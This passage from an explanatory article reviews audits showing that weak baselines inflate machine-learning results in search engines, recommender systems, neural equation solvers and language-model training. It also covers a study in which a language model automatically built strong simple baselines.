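This comes to 0.350 for five tries, 0.358 for 30 and 0.359 for 100. Even if the two models are the same, an author who tries 30 settings for the new model and one for the baseline will report an average gain of 0.028, and the new model will come out ahead 30 times out of 31. In this example, going from 30 tries to 100 adds only about 0.001, so the baseline mainly needs a decent search, not exactly as many tries as the new model. If good settings are rare, the extra tries matter more.

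### Search engines

Weak baselines were common before deep learning. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated the results of 108 papers on search engines published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The papers used test collections from TREC, a series of public evaluations that supplies documents, queries and judgements of which documents are relevant.

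On the standard search task, scores on the same collection did not rise over the decade, although they should have if each paper had improved on the best earlier work. Many results from 2008 were below the median of ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search engine, did better on one collection than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The lack of progress was easy to miss because the papers rarely used the same test, using 83 variants of 11 collections between them.

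Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, partly corrected this picture. The 2009 graphs mixed short queries with long, detailed ones, and many of the best TREC scores came from long queries. For short queries alone, papers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it. The decade had therefore produced some real progress, even though many baselines were weak.

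Kharazmi and colleagues also asked whether a gain over a weak baseline predicts a gain over a strong one. In one test, they applied several methods of diversifying search results to 71 existing systems of different quality. They concluded that a significant gain over a weak system was a poor predictor of one over a strong system, and that some techniques made strong systems worse. Testing against several weak systems didn't solve the problem. A likely reason is that a strong system already avoids some of the errors the new technique would fix. The longer report of the survey *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) found that gains from standard techniques added up on average, but not in every combination.

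### Recommender systems

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, ran a similar check on neural recommenders. They searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep models for producing ranked recommendations. Using the original code and data, they could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those seven.

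One of these methods, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. In its basic form, the similarity of items A and B is

users who chose both / (√(users of A × users of B) + h)

Suppose 100 people watched one film, 64 watched another and 40 watched both. With h = 0, the similarity is 40/80 = 0.5. If one person is the only viewer of two obscure films, the films get 1/1 = 1, so they look like a perfect match. Setting h to 20 lowers the first similarity to 0.4 and the second to 0.05.

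The paper on Collaborative Memory Networks, one of the deep models, had compared the network with a version of ItemKNN that left out h. After tuning, ItemKNN put the right item in the top five for 81.2% of users on a dataset of research papers, against 80.7% for the network. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3%, against 42.0% for the network.

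The choice of test set was also a problem. A model called SpectralCF found 50% more of the relevant items than the best simple method on the Movielens test set released with the model. But that test set favoured popular items far more than a random split would. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items.

The seventh model, Mult-VAE, beat the nearest-neighbour and graph methods by 10% to 20%. But it beat SLIM, a well-tuned linear model, by at most 5%, and on Netflix data, which of the two did better depended on the measure. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural models.

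A baseline can also be weak because the right method was run badly. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examines five years of papers on predicting film ratings in Movielens 10M, a dataset of ten million ratings. The table gives the error (RMSE), so lower is better.

| Method | Earlier papers | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
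| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian version with dates and viewing histories | – | 0.7485 |
| MRMA, the best newer method | 0.7634 | – |

The two earlier figures in the first row come from papers that ran essentially the same method, yet they differ by 0.023, which is more than the 0.018 by which the new methods proposed between 2013 and 2017 had lowered the error in total. When Rendle and colleagues set up Bayesian matrix factorisation carefully, it matched the best of those methods, and additions known for about a decade lowered its error well below theirs. Many of the newer methods weren't neural networks, so this audit is more about baselines in general than about depth.

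The earlier papers otherwise followed good practice by searching over settings and reporting standard deviations. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, but the rerun gave an error 0.056 lower than the published one for that method. A standard deviation measures how much results vary within one set-up, so it can't show whether the set-up itself is good.

A later audit found the same problems. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined neural models designed to infer why a person is browsing, such as to buy a gift. From 88 papers they selected 13 recent ones published in leading venues and could run the code for five. Each of those five models was less accurate than at least one tuned traditional method.

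The original papers fixed the length of many baselines' vectors, often at 32 or 64 numbers. One paper described this as making the comparison fair. But the best length differs between models, and on Movielens 10M, matrix factorisation kept improving as its vectors grew to 512 numbers. Weak results also spread through copying, as when one of the five papers took most of its baseline scores unchanged from another.

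The complex models were also far slower to train. On a fashion dataset with 1.7 million interactions, a graph network called KGIN took about 33 hours, while ItemKNN took less than three minutes and was more accurate.

### Equation solvers and language models

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, audited neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Standard solvers usually divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers hope networks can produce a good enough answer much faster.

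The audit covered 82 papers that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's, and 76 of them claimed that the network did better. McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 against two rules. A fair comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal, and it must use an efficient standard method. They judged that 60 papers broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. Reported gains tended to be smaller in the fair comparisons.

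The first rule matters because the same solver can run much faster on a coarser grid. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells and an 8 × 8 grid has 64. If the time per cell stays the same, the coarse version runs 64 times faster. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse version, its reported speedup shouldn't include that factor of 64.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one of the other three, the network's speedup fell from about 1,000 times to seven times. They had mostly chosen highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

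McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 80% mentioned speed or cost relative to standard solvers in the abstract. Of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are well known to be slower than standard solvers on such problems, only 8% did. Someone reading only published claims would therefore get too favourable a picture, even if every baseline were strong.

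Recent work on language models has had a similar problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 check by Chandak and colleagues of seven papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The papers reported scores for the models before this training that were well below those published elsewhere, which made the training look more effective.

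### Baselines written by a language model

Building a good baseline takes time and knowledge of the task, which is one reason audits are rare. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could build one. They took 36 prediction tasks, such as predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, from articles that introduced or studied a deep learning method. The articles were published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals.

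Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, received the training data, the test inputs and a description of the task. It had to write a single script that trained a model and made predictions within 30 minutes, on ordinary processors and without internet access or pretrained models. The researchers kept the test answers outside its environment. They ran five independent attempts at each task and took the median score.

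To compare tasks with different measures, they defined simple baseline strength as

(baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep model − trivial predictor)

The trivial predictor usually outputs a constant, such as the average of the training data. In predicting how well chemicals dissolve, the trivial predictor had an error of 1.10 and the deep model had an error of 0.95. A baseline with an error of 1.00 would have a strength of (1.00 − 1.10) / (0.95 − 1.10), or about 67%. A strength of 100% means the baseline matched the deep model.

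Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published deep model. The language model's script failed in 23 of the 180 attempts, and the researchers left these out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

A strength of 95% can mean very different things. For four of the tasks, the table uses the published errors to calculate the error a baseline would need for a strength of 95%.

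| Task | Trivial predictor | Deep model | Error needed for 95% | Excess over deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1% |
| Protein–drug binding | 2.17 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 3% |
| Strength of composite materials | 667 | 212 | 235 | 11% |
| Energy of carbon chains | 11.2 | 0.254 | 0.80 | 216% |

On the carbon chains, the trivial predictor is so inaccurate that a baseline could make errors three times as large as the deep model's and still score 95%. A chemist might find such a baseline useless. Ellington and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the trivial predictor, and that equal increases in strength are not necessarily equally useful. The 12 tasks where the baseline matched or beat the deep model are easier to interpret, because the choice of trivial predictor can't change which model has the better score.

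The baselines weren't always simple. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" model and allowed neural networks. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The study therefore compares specialised deep methods with quick, ordinary modelling, and is weaker evidence about whether a task needs non-linear layers.

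The task notes also stated the score to beat in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This could affect how much work the language model does or which method it picks, though it doesn't reveal the test answers. Ellington and colleagues tested nine tasks without the notes, including four of the 36. Results were about the same on three of those four. On the fourth, which predicts finger forces from nerve recordings, strength fell from 101% to 15%. The notes for that task had also included advice to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and losing this advice probably explains the drop.

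The language model may also have seen some of the articles or datasets during its own training, but tests on the nine tasks suggest that memory wasn't the main source of its success. Median strength was 88% with the full text of the article and all the training data, and 82% with the data but no text. It fell to 17% with the abstract and the test inputs but no training data.

The 36 tasks aren't a random sample of the literature. They come from open-access articles with public data and were the first set the researchers found that covered enough fields and journals. Six had a median strength below 50%. All six supplied raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or the positions of atoms, from which a model has to learn useful features. Deep networks may have a real advantage on such data, though the baselines came close to the deep model on several other tasks with similar inputs. All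 six also had at least one failed attempt, so some of the scripts may just have been poor.

### Did the auditors undertune the new models?

An auditor who tunes the baseline carefully but runs the new model only once would repeat the original mistake in reverse. The audits guard against this to different degrees. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each simple method 35 trials and generally ran the deep models with the settings reported as best for the same data in the original papers. This is reasonable, since researchers have good reason to tune their own models well, but it does not show how much the deep models would have gained from another 35 trials.

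The settings supplied with a model's code can also be poor. DGCF, one of the intent-aware models, had a published recall of 0.179 on the Gowalla dataset, where recall is the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20. Shehzad and colleagues got only 0.133 with the supplied settings. Settings from another team's systematic search raised this to about 0.173. A simple method based on random walks beat all three figures with 0.183, but an audit that used only the supplied settings would have greatly exaggerated its lead.

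Rendle and colleagues avoided this problem on Movielens 10M by comparing the baselines with published scores, though they acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning. Ellington and colleagues also used published scores, but on 13 of their tasks they compared the baseline's result on one split of the data with a single published figure for several splits, which could favour either model.

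The number of baselines also matters. If a new model and five baselines are equally good and chance alone decides their order, at least one baseline will beat the new model five times out of six. When the margins are small, a loss to at least one simple method is therefore weak evidence against the new model. The evidence is much stronger against two of the intent-aware models, DCCF and BIGCF, which lost on all three datasets to every personalised baseline the researchers could run.

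Tuning both sides with the same hyperparameter search, as Ruffinelli and colleagues did for link prediction, answers the objection better. Complex models sometimes still perform well against carefully tuned baselines, as some did in a study of graph-based recommenders that Shehzad and colleagues cite.

### What researchers have tried

A shared benchmark helps only if people have a reason to improve the old methods on it. The Netflix Prize rewarded low error regardless of method, so teams kept rerunning plain matrix factorisation, and the method's published error fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. On Movielens 10M, also a shared benchmark, the baselines stayed poor for years. Rendle and colleagues blame the incentives, because a better result from an old method is hard to publish.

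Armstrong and colleagues built evaluatIR.org, a public database of search-engine test results, so that reviewers could compare a new score with the best earlier ones. They expected resistance because many new methods would look uncompetitive. Seven years later, Kharazmi and colleagues found that researchers were still testing against weak baselines.

The main conference on recommender systems opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the track's first six years, when it grew from two papers a year to 22. They found better documentation and transparency, but the studies mostly relied on the same few datasets, models and measures as the rest of the field. Sharing of working code may not have improved much. Shehzad and colleagues could run the code for 38% of the papers they selected, close to the 39% that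 Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced in 2019, though both samples were small.

Equal tuning budgets remove the gap that comes from trying 30 settings for one model and only one for the other. They don't guarantee a fair result, because the search may leave out settings that one model needs. The two large link prediction benchmarks both used wide searches, yet ranked ConvE and DistMult differently. Rendle and colleagues add that some important choices, such as how to shuffle the data or set the starting values, are often left out of the search. Someone who knows a method well will make these choices without thinking to report them.

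McGreivy and Hakim propose registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Researchers would then have less reason to choose a weak baseline or hide a loss. McGreivy and Hakim also want funders to set challenge problems that standard methods can't already solve, with a clear test of success.

Automatic baselines could make checking take much less effort. On the nine tasks, a single 30-minute attempt had a mean strength of 88%. When the language model could revise its script for five hours, the mean rose to 96%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In these longer runs, the model could also read notes that often gave the score to beat. Ellington and colleagues suggest that authors run such a check before submitting a paper and that reviewers use it to test the paper's claims.
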